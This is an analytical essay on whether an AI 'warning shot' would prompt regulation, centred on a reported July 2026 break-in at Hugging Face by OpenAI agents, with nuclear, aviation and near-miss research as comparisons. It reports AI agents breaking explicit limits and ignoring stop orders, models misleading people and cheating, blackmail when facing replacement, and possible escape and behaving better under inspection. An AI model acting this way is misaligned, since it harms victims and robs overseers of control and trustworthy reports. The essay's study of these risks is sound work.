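known incidents = tasks × misconduct per task × share noticed × share disclosed

Known incidents could rise to about 4.9 times their previous number without any change in agents' behaviour if people gave agents three times as many tasks, noticed a 30 per cent larger share of the misconduct and posted a 25 per cent larger share of what they noticed. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies has the real ones.

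The count can also mislead in the other direction. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. If so, the share of incidents that people notice may be falling, and the number of known incidents could decline even as misconduct increased.

The later figures do not show steady growth either. Eastern Eye reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far in the year. If the Observatory was still counting in the same way, July roughly matched the month to mid-March, and June had about half as many incidents. The break-in also made AI misconduct front-page news in July, which may have prompted people to post. However, the Observatory reports that a growing share of cases is severe, which publicity alone would not obviously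 cause.

To turn a count of incidents into a rate, researchers must divide it by the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. The rate can vary greatly depending on which occasions they count.

| Record | Incidents | What the researchers searched | Incidents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: agents acting clearly against users' intentions | 44 | No fixed total | Unknown |
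| Shaffer Shane and colleagues: scheming and related behaviour | 698 | 183,420 screened posts on X | 1 in 263 posts, which is not a rate per task |
| Fortune, on Anthropic's first search | 3 | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| The Next Web, on Anthropic's wider search | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

Anthropic's two searches cover mostly the same incidents, but their rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500. The wider search presumably included a lot of work in which Claude had no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. The most useful denominator would be the number of tasks in which an agent had the means to break a limit and something to gain by it, with separate figures for each model. In the July test, for example, the agents' discussions were heavily concentrated on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and a single rate for all tasks would have obscured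 this.

Public sources cannot supply such figures. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that these sources can reveal anomalies, but that many of the most informative records, such as internal logs, belong to companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers rerun the models involved. Reruns would also show how often an agent repeats its misconduct.

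### Where experiments and records agree and clash

The experiments and the incident records both show that models will break explicit limits to finish a task, and that some will mislead people about it. The cases involve models from several developers, so the July agents were not anomalies. Højmark and colleagues note that METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in, than by any other public model tested with the same software. An incident that shows only this common tendency is therefore weak evidence of a coming takeover.

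The experiments and the incident records differ on self-preservation. Models in the 2025 experiments often resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no explicit case in the incident records of an agent trying to preserve its own goals. The closest case to blackmail is the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, and it was trying to get its code accepted. The experiments may have exaggerated the tendency, or real users may seldom threaten to replace an agent that knows their secrets. An agent that was waiting for a better opportunity to act would also be missing from the records.

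The evidence on whether behaviour is improving also conflicts. Anthropic suggested in SecurityWeek that models trained since its summer incidents are considerably less reckless, while the Observatory reports more incidents and worse ones. They could both be right, since if misconduct per task halves while the number of tasks grows tenfold, there will be five times as many incidents. A developer judging its training methods should look at the rate, but the chance that some agent does serious damage depends on the total number of incidents.

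The two kinds of evidence also differ in safety training. The o3 versions that broke their promises had received none, whereas most agents in the Observatory's records were commercial products whose developers had trained them to behave. Some of these agents still ignored direct orders to stop. Safety training evidently does not eliminate such behavior, and nobody can say how much it helps without knowing the total number of cases from which the incidents came.

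## Arguments over whether a warning shot would bring regulation

Legislators might act on an incident even if it is weak evidence about takeover, so the claim that warning shots bring regulation needs its own evidence. At least one AI company's chief executive seems to believe that claim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the executive had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate".

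### Why a visible failure might create political will

A legislator who votes to restrict AI before anything has gone wrong imposes definite costs on companies because of a danger that experts dispute. After an accident, the legislator can point to a victim, a sequence of events and a company that failed to prevent them. Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on an American congressman's website, uses an incident in this way, pointing out that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have committed a felony. Voters can understand a break-in more easily than misalignment, which few of them have a view on.

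An accident doesn't have to change many opinions to bring regulation. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters already want strict rules on AI, but only 2 per cent would change their vote over it. A politician can ignore them all and lose few votes. If an accident raises the 2 per cent to 10, the politician has a reason to act, even if support for strict rules stays at 60 per cent. Everyone who sees the news also knows that everyone else has seen it, which is how Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works. This makes a politician who speaks up less likely to look eccentric.

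Political scientists have found that policy often stays the same for years and then changes quickly after a shock. Campaigners try to be ready for such moments. *The most urgent warning shot yet*, a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, covers the July break-in alongside a request from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies for the "tools" to slow down.

### Soares and the lesson of the pandemic

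Four years before the break-in, Nate Soares argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) that none of this would be enough. He recalled urging effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, to treat the COVID-19 pandemic as practice for AI by getting governments to handle biological risks sensibly. His main example was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or lethal to study them.

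Soares thought this should be far easier than regulating AI, where the commercial interests are enormous and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. The pandemic had cost tens of millions of lives and trillions of dollars. He saw little support for the research beyond a few scientists who found it interesting, and governments often funded it themselves. Yet campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He concluded that if governments could not manage this even after a disaster, they would not manage to regulate AI.

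He had some sympathy with the hope that advisers who worry about such risks will be more senior, and so more influential, when an AI disaster comes. But he thought anyone who relies on this hope must explain why reasonable advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, because governments are large and inconsistent. He thought there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance of a sane government response to AI. The commenter Vaniver objected that failing at something easy is still evidence about harder things. Both are right, but they leave open how strong the evidence is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that governments are capable of handling dangerous technology, and that capable governments would fail to ban this research 30 per cent of the time and incapable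 ones 90 per cent. The failure should then lower their estimate that governments are capable from 50 per cent to 25. That is a large change, but a few good examples of governments succeeding could reverse it.

Other commenters doubted that the pandemic had been a warning about laboratories. Nobody has established that the virus came from one, and a government that thinks it came from animals has no particular reason to restrict research. Rob Bensinger, who defended Soares, answered that governments had also neglected vaccine development. That point is hard to answer, because vaccines would help against a virus of either origin. Bensinger added that the step from a possible laboratory leak to a certain one is much shorter than the step from the misconduct of a weak AI to the danger of a superintelligent one.

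In reply, Kaj Sotala recalled research by the philosopher Anders Sandberg on what governments manage to ban. As Sotala remembered it, Sandberg had found that governments can easily ban a thing if hardly anyone wants it. That is true of human cloning, but many people want AI. This is a better argument for Soares's conclusion than the comparison with the pandemic, because it explains why AI in particular would be hard to restrict.

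Governments have since done a little more about gain-of-function research. *Will there be warning shots?*, a chapter in Soares and Yudkowsky's online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research, though countries had hardly coordinated. The American government had also stopped funding it in 2014 but later let the moratorium lapse. Soares's example therefore now shows a slow, partial and reversible response rather than none. That would hardly reassure someone who shares Cotra's worry about the next few months. A conservative opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, uses the failure to argue for acting sooner.

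### Whether developers would stop using the AI

Some who disagreed with Soares had never expected much from governments. The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah replied that a warning shot would matter mainly by influencing AI companies. A company's leaders can change course in a week without needing to pass a law. Hubinger meant companies already sensitive to the risk, and Shah thought a warning shot would lead to more work on alignment.

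Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*, made rough estimates of how likely a warning shot was and how much it would help. Larsen thought a warning shot had less than a 10 per cent chance of happening. If one did happen, he gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would put far more effort into safety and a 70 per cent chance that this would be enough, for a combined chance of 56 per cent. Lifland thought a warning shot was 75 per cent likely. But he gave a 50 per cent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan, 35 per cent that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5 per cent that the plan would turn a doomed future into a good one. These last three estimates multiply to about 0.9 per cent.

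The two forecasts are not strictly comparable, because Lifland counted only futures that would otherwise end badly. Still, most of the gap comes from Larsen and Lifland's disagreement about whether any likely response would be enough. They disagreed much less about whether people would respond.

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris questioned even the common assumption that a company would stop using a powerful model if it caught the model trying to escape. Employees who wanted to keep using the model could argue that it had happened only once, that nobody could explain it, and that the model might have been imitating science fiction. They could add that competitors had equally dangerous models and would not stop. Some of these arguments would be reasonable, since one attempt can't show whether a model has a lasting aim or malfunctioned at random. Catching the model would also suggest that the safeguards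 worked. Shlegeris therefore wanted companies to prepare to use models safely even when they had reason to think the models were working against them.

OpenAI's response to the July agents partly supports him. The company deactivated the unreleased research model, which earned it nothing, but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol to the public. It had some reason to treat the models differently, because few of the agents ran on Sol and customers use Sol with safeguards that the test had removed.

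### What people have to know beforehand

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is a mistake for campaigners to expect that a disaster will persuade the public. She imagines an AI that runs intensive care machines and decides that letting the patients die would minimise costs and suffering. Several thousand people die in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and one victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some who accept it argue about whether doctors should have kept the patients alive.

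Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know it would confirm that AI is dangerous, can recognise it quickly when it happens, and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was that warning for her. She knew enough linguistics to have firm expectations about what computers could not do. When ChatGPT did one of those things, she left her job in another field and started the group within months, but most people who were amazed by ChatGPT did nothing similar.

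Elmore's account risks becoming circular, because whenever an event fails to persuade people, one can say afterwards that they were not prepared. It can be tested if people state in advance what would change their minds. Joshua Gans came close to doing this when he asked for evidence of harm, and he changed his mind in August. His case fits the account and also shows that a person can be prepared without already being worried, as long as they have committed to a standard.

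The supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book describes how even prepared people can miss a warning. Around 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. When models did these things in laboratories, it was only some of the time and in contrived settings, and the public paid little attention. Each slightly more serious attempt then looked like old news. Soares and Yudkowsky also reject the idea that harm will grow in proportion to ability, with an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence destroying a tenth of the planet. They wrote this in August 2025. The July break-in did make news, which counts against the idea that people will ignore every attempt until one succeeds.

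People still disagree about what the news meant. Higgins argued in October that the panic had already done damage. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the language of the official inquiries. They think that investigators who focus on how the models behaved rather than on what managers decided may end up giving the company a defence. Oliver Habryka anticipated this kind of reaction in his 2022 reply to Soares, guessing that people would blame a future incident on one company's bad chief executive and conclude nothing about AI in general. Nguyen and colleagues' reading could still lead to strict rules for companies, but it is less likely to lead to limits on how capable AI may become.

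### Eight criteria for a successful warning shot

In 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI proposed eight criteria that an event must meet to prompt an effective response. They count a response as effective only if it makes a real difference to the risk of extinction. One of their main test cases was a cyberattack in which AI helps disable critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity.

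| Criterion | What it requires | The cyberattack example |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Probable, since such attacks have happened before and AI agents make them easier |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to prevent something worse | Plausible, since the targets and the tools already exist |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
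| Sudden | People experience a single moment, not a slow change | Doubtful, if attacks get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them reconsider | Doubtful, after years of warnings and films |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did | Fairly likely, since the speed of an attack or a developer's records may reveal it |
| Producing backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful, because AI is also useful for defence |
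| Response available | A suitable policy already exists, with advocates in a position to promote it | Left out, because it depends little on the kind of event |

Earlier attacks, carried out without capable AI agents, show that technical seriousness does not determine how much attention an attack gets. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but did not touch the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

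Some of the criteria conflict. Frequent attacks make a dramatic one more likely, but they also get people used to attacks, so a dramatic one would surprise them less. A more severe attack would still surprise people, but it might leave governments too busy with the damage to do anything about AI.

Backlash is the hardest criterion for a cyberattack to meet. Suppose attackers use AI agents to cut off a city's water for four days. The agents find weaknesses faster than the utility's staff can repair them, so the utility buys an AI system that can keep up. Other utilities do the same, and the legislature votes money to help them. Each buyer acts sensibly, and their spending funds faster AI development. AI companies also gain a public-spirited reason to build stronger models, because the next attackers will have stronger ones too. Anthropic gave the same reason for continuing to develop its models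 after it disrupted a 2025 hacking campaign in which Claude had done most of the work, saying that the abilities that had helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for defence.

Soares and Yudkowsky expect the same response to other disasters. If an AI helped a terrorist make a biological weapon, companies might say the world urgently needed a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies might say the AI had not been intelligent enough to see through the trick.

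This effect may weaken after enough attacks, if people stop believing that AI defences can keep up. But if a hostile state was behind the attacks, people would probably direct most of their anger at that state.

The criteria are also demanding because an event has to meet all eight. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being met, independently of the others, a single event would meet them all about 17 per cent of the time. But there may be many such events, and with ten, the probability that at least one would meet all eight criteria is about 84 per cent. The real figure should be lower, because people get used to incidents and because whatever prevents a backlash after one attack will probably prevent it after the next. The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. They also say that good policy might come from many small steps instead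 of one large shock.

Their conclusion depends as much on their standard of success as on the arithmetic. A law that made water companies secure their computers would not meet that standard, because it would not restrain AI development, but most people would call it regulation. An incident is therefore much more likely to bring some regulation than the kind these researchers want. Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that hype about the break-in steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. According to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, wanted companies to report attacks by AI agents publicly but did not endorse a bill that would let the government throttle or shut down a model.

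### Acting without a disaster

In August 2026, a writer who had followed the debate for more than 15 years argued more hopefully that nobody needed to wait for a catastrophe. The writer said that concern had grown throughout that time, and very fast since the start of 2026, and that job losses could turn the public against AI without any escape or attack. People also get angry about much smaller problems, which suggested to the writer that they have yet to pay attention to AI risk rather than that they are indifferent to it.

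The main argument is that politicians who understood the risk of an AI takeover would treat it as they treat a possible war with a rival power. A takeover could kill everyone, including them, and it might come without a warning. In most disasters that led to new laws, the politicians who had delayed were unlikely to be victims, so they could wait for a public outcry. The argument's best comparison is with nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one.

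The comparison also shows the flaw in the argument, because a leader who thinks AI is as dangerous as a hostile army may want to get the strongest AI first. Jacob Cannell used the same history against Soares's critics in 2022, pointing out that governments listened to the scientists who warned them and then hurried to build the bomb. Fear for their own lives would lead leaders to hold back only if they believed that AI would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, and that their rivals would hold back too.

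The COVID-19 pandemic partly tests the theory that politicians will regulate AI if it threatens them personally, because the disease endangered politicians too and put the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, in intensive care. Governments took drastic action against it but did much less to prevent the next pandemic. Politicians seem to act on personal danger when it is immediate, but the theory requires them to act while the danger is still a prediction.

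One critic of the theory made a similar objection about people in general, arguing that most beliefs about such subjects come from emotion and that people learn poorly from history and even worse from abstract forecasts. But the critic thought a vivid scenario, a film or even a video game might supply the emotion without the deaths of a real disaster. This middle position is plausible, but it has the problem Elmore raised, that an audience can feel alarmed and still have no idea what to do.

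Some actions need less political will than others. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA proposes regular meetings that would each produce a classified assessment of the most plausible dangers and ways to reduce them. The government could start these meetings without a new agency or law. Fortune's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) described interest in that question among politicians in Britain at the end of July. The break-in had already been public for more than a week, so their interest is weak evidence that politicians act without an incident.

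American presidential hopefuls had a chance to show such concern in August. Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of three AI companies, demanding that they pause and stop building machines that people cannot control. Axios then asked nearly 20 possible candidates for 2028 three questions about AI. According to Mint Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026), only one gave a direct answer, and Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg did not respond. Candidates who believed their own lives were at stake would have had a strong reason to answer, though some may have been waiting for the midterm elections in November, and politicians can worry in private about questions they avoid in public.

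## How past accidents and near misses changed rules and judgement

Nuclear power and aviation had frightening incidents long before AI did, and the government responses are on record. Some incidents led to new rules within months, but at least one led to almost no change until hundreds of people had died. Psychologists have also run experiments on how near misses change the risks people are willing to take.

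### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea of the focusing event, defines it as an event that is sudden, visible and fairly rare, and that either does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible. The harm falls mainly on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time, which leaves officials little time to prepare a reassuring account. A near miss can therefore be a focusing event, but only if people hear about it.

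A new rule takes more than public attention. Another political scientist, John Kingdon, argued that policy changes when a problem becomes undeniable, a workable solution already exists and the political mood is favourable. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international relations, explains that these conditions together open a brief "policy window", and somebody has to be ready to push a proposal through it. Suppose a ferry capsizes because its crew left a door open. If engineers have already designed a cheap door alarm and the transport minister faces an election, the alarm may soon be compulsory. If nobody has designed one, the minister can only order an inquiry, and public attention may have faded by the time it reports.

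The Option Space applies this theory to the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in two months. Several countries then set up AI safety institutes, and European legislators amended their AI Act. But the international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced only non-binding declarations.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after a cooling fault that other mechanical failures and operators' mistakes made worse. Very little radiation escaped and there were no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

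After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, which reported that October. Its findings led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. The changes to training came mostly from the investigations, but emergency planning zones around reactors had been proposed before the accident. A federal task force recommended them in December 1978, and the regulator made plans for them compulsory in 1980.

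After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, companies cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and the regulator approved no new ones until 2012. But American utilities had begun cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing became expensive. Campaigners against advanced AI hope that a near miss will slow down the whole technology. The nuclear industry was already in trouble before its accident, however, whereas demand for AI is still growing.

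The accident did not lead to a treaty. The UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending experts to inspect plants when governments asked. The Option Space attributes this mild reaction to the lack of harm abroad. The accident had exposed faults in American regulation, which the United States could correct alone.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 conventions

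The explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. At first, about 116,000 people had to leave their homes, and another 210,000 moved after 1990.

Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments had adopted two binding conventions through the IAEA. One requires a country to warn others of a nuclear accident whose effects may cross its borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and give help. Negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines the IAEA had issued on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985. The IAEA also had technical experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The Option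 Space argues that without such a body the negotiations would probably have taken years, and notes that countries spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

The speed is less impressive because the conventions cover only what governments do after an accident, not how safe reactors are. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. After an AI disaster, governments might likewise agree quickly to warn each other about escaped agents but take much longer to agree on which systems companies may build.

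Nuclear operators also founded a world association after Chernobyl, modelled on the institute that American companies had set up after Three Mile Island. Three Mile Island was a near miss that produced no treaty, but it led to an institute that other countries could copy seven years later.

### The cargo door of the DC-10

In June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 burst open in flight near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure made part of the cabin floor collapse onto the control cables. The pilots landed the plane, and all 67 people on board survived. A cargo door had already burst open during a ground test in 1970, before the DC-10 entered service.

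Within weeks, American accident investigators recommended a safer lock, and vents that would protect the floor if a door failed again. The Federal Aviation Administration could have made changes compulsory, but it let the manufacturer handle them through voluntary bulletins to airlines. In March 1974, the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened shortly after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control and all 346 people on board died. The regulator made changes to the door compulsory only after this crash.

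After Windsor, there was, in Kingdon's terms, a known problem and a workable solution, but little political pressure. A compulsory order would have embarrassed a manufacturer that was competing hard for sales, and there were no deaths to outweigh that concern.

People remember Windsor mainly because of the Paris crash. Sandman (2015), a risk communication consultant, points out in *Warning, or False Alarm* that experts and journalists look for earlier near misses after every serious accident and almost always find some. Nobody lists the near misses that were not followed by an accident. The DC-10 case shows that a regulator can waste a clear warning, but not how often regulators do so or how often a near miss comes before a disaster.

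### Five conditions for an international agreement

The Option Space compared Three Mile Island and Chernobyl with the discovery of the ozone hole and the COVID-19 pandemic to find out when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It concluded that an agreement is more likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, a solution is available, and an institution can already bring countries together and draft a text.

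The ozone case shows how long preparation can take. Chemists warned in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Industry held off regulation for a decade. When scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN's environment programme already had a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, and countries have since phased out 98 per cent of the chemicals it covers.

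The ratings below follow the newsletter's account of each case.

| Event | Institution ready | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Interests aligned | Solution available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mainly for American regulators | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol after two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions after five months |
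| COVID-19, from 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | In part | Pandemic Agreement in 2025, without the United States |

Four cases are too few to test five conditions. Chernobyl and the ozone hole met all of them, so the comparison cannot show which ones mattered. It is also hard to judge whether interests were aligned, because a successful treaty makes them look aligned in retrospect. In a fair test, someone would rate each case using only what people knew before the negotiations.

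The choice of cases is a further weakness. The Option Space says it picked events that are well documented, are often mentioned in discussions of AI governance, and led to different amounts of cooperation. Events become famous partly because they had large effects, so these criteria tend to leave out those that changed nothing, such as the Windsor incident. The cases also differ in kind. Chernobyl was a full disaster, as the newsletter notes, and Three Mile Island, the only near miss among the four, produced no treaty. The comparison therefore gives little reason to expect an international agreement after an incident that does limited harm.

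Two events that the newsletter mentions only briefly fit its conclusions less well. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, a clear cause and the same agency ready to act, but it led only to a non-binding plan. The 2003 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS was much smaller than COVID-19, but governments revised the International Health Regulations two years later. The newsletter does not count this as a new treaty, but the regulations are legally binding. Governments had asked for the revision in 1995, so here too the work was under way before the outbreak. Soares asks only whether governments banned a particular kind of research, which makes a partial success like this easy to miss.

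The Option Space calls its conditions a rough map, not a predictive model, and is fairly pessimistic when it applies them to AI. Investigators may struggle to decide whether a failure came from the model, its deployment or misuse. No international body has both the technical expertise and the standing to convene rival powers, and those powers may see an advantage in acting alone. The paper expects narrow responses to particular incidents and recommends using each incident to prepare policies for a larger crisis.

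OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the July break-in within days of Hugging Face's announcement, although experts still disagree about whether to blame the models, their training or the company's security. Both companies are based in the United States and the harm was small, so the incident resembles Three Mile Island more than Chernobyl. If the comparison holds, domestic rules and new industry bodies are more likely than a treaty.

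### Why a narrow escape can reassure people

Rules also depend on how rule-makers judge an event. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project that ended in success, failure or a near miss, in which chance helped to avert failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, while ratings after a failure were clearly different. An organisation that judges people this way has little reason to investigate what nearly went wrong.

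In further experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, participants planned the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover that might suffer wheel damage. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Its members felt less at risk, even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

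The effect also appears in more everyday decisions. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked people whether they would buy flood insurance for a home they had just bought in a hurricane-prone area. According to ASIS International's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011), the roughly 100 participants included MBA students and people with an interest in risk. One group heard nothing about earlier storms, another heard of a near miss the year before, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew about near misses were less likely to buy insurance, including those with a special interest in risk.

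Near misses can also lead people to take more risk. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, with participants who had different amounts of experience with such hazards. People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss) underestimated the danger and took more risk. Interpreting it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) counteracted this effect. Both labels describe how people interpret an event rather than the event itself.

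Suppose a hurricane turns out to sea an hour before it would have hit a town. One resident remembers an undamaged house, while another remembers a tree that crushed an empty car in the next street and thinks about who might have been inside. The storm is equally good evidence about future hurricanes for both, but the second resident is more likely to board up the windows next time. Dillon's *Close encounters* attributes the difference to how dangerous the hazard seems, not to a new estimate of how likely it is. People often mistake luck for proof that they were safe, so a lucky escape can reassure them as much as a good defence can.

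Harmless near misses seem to make people less cautious partly by making them more optimistic. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that a harmless near miss made participants more optimistic in general, and that this optimism made them less likely to protect themselves against a hurricane. The near miss did not change their willingness to take risks, which was measured separately.

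Sandman reads this research as showing that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear of no near miss at all. On this reading, an alarming account removes the false reassurance but doesn't make people more cautious than if they had heard nothing. Sandman makes an exception for very vivid events such as Three Mile Island, which the public saw as a real accident and the nuclear industry saw as proof that its safety systems worked.

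The July break-in can be read either way. People who hear that Hugging Face shut out the intruders will probably think its defences worked, while those who hear that most of the agents had already stopped, for reasons investigators could not establish, may put the outcome down to luck. The experiments suggest that the first account would reassure people, but that the second might only return them to their level of concern before July.

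### Experiments with real stakes

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a hazard, and imagined losses may not affect people as real ones do. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) therefore had 160 people play for money on a roulette wheel with 18 fields. One field cost an uninsured player 18 units and the others cost nothing, so a fair price for insurance was 1 unit. A near miss occurred when the wheel stopped next to the losing field. Everyone knew the odds, so a near miss gave them no new information.

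When participants stated individually what insurance was worth to them, near misses made no significant difference. When they traded insurance with one another, buyers offered about 0.26 units more after a near miss and sellers asked for about 0.14 more, though the evidence for sellers was weaker. These changes are modest, since the average buyer's bid across the experiment was about 2.2 units, but they are toward caution, the opposite of what Dillon and Tinsley found.

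Heinrich and colleagues suggest that traders were reacting to what they expected others to do. They cannot be sure, because results in the market did not differ significantly from those in a group that saw one another's valuations but did not trade. They also describe the earlier studies as hypothetical, although the published screens for the Mars experiment describe payoffs to students. The reassuring effect of near misses seems to depend on the setting, and it may be weaker when people know the odds exactly.

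The evidence from real hazards is mixed too. Heinrich and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which people who had escaped flood damage let their insurance lapse. But Dillon describes research on Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after many people had evacuated. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor part in people's decisions about leaving.

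None of these studies involved legislators or AI incidents. The market result may be the most relevant to politics, because legislators also watch what others do, and a near miss could influence them even if nobody privately changed their estimate of the danger. Dillon notes that researchers still need to study groups in which some members have had a reassuring experience and others an alarming one.

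### When reassurance is reasonable

Relaxing after a near miss is not always a mistake. Sandman argues that it depends on whether people know how often near misses turn into accidents. Suppose a chemical plant has one explosion for every 50 near misses. If near misses rise from 50 a year to 100, its managers should expect two explosions a year instead of one, so each near miss is a warning.

Someone who doesn't know that ratio can reasonably treat each near miss that ends well as some evidence that accidents are rare, as Cowen did with the mild harm of the July break-in. Safety professionals tend to reason from the ratio and other people tend not to, so the same report can alarm the professionals and reassure everyone else.

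Nobody knows this ratio for AI takeover, because no takeover has happened. Even a long series of harmless escapes would reveal little about it, since later agents will be more capable.

Aviation relies less on such impressions because it collects near misses systematically. University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) explains that anyone working in American aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment. Analysts combine these reports with flight data, so they may notice, before anyone crashes, that planes are starting to approach a particular runway too fast. A pilot writing in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* describes reporting a flight that strayed into restricted airspace. Another transmission had drowned out part of an instruction, and the pilot had heard permission to enter instead of an order to stay out. Nothing happened,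 but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has proposed a voluntary, confidential system for reporting AI near misses. Such a system would be useful whatever one believes about takeover, because it would also catch ordinary failures. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, says that secrecy about nuclear weapons incidents prevents organisations from learning from them. When the mishandling of six American warheads became known in 2007, the US Air Force changed its procedures, including how it labelled weapons in storage.

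The comparison with aviation has limits. There have been enough crashes for analysts to check whether a supposed early sign does come before accidents, but there have been no AI takeovers to check against. Confidential reports would also miss any AI incident that nobody noticed, and an AI system, unlike an aircraft with a faulty door, may behave better during inspections.

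## What governments and companies did after July 2026

The months after OpenAI's admission on July 21 are the closest thing to a test of whether a warning shot brings regulation. Legislators, AI companies and foreign governments all responded, some within days. But the US government had begun to change its approach to AI three months earlier, so some of what followed would probably have happened without the break-in.

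### What was already under way

The Trump administration came into office wanting to remove what little federal regulation of AI there was. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this prompted the administration to start acting as a gatekeeper for the industry.

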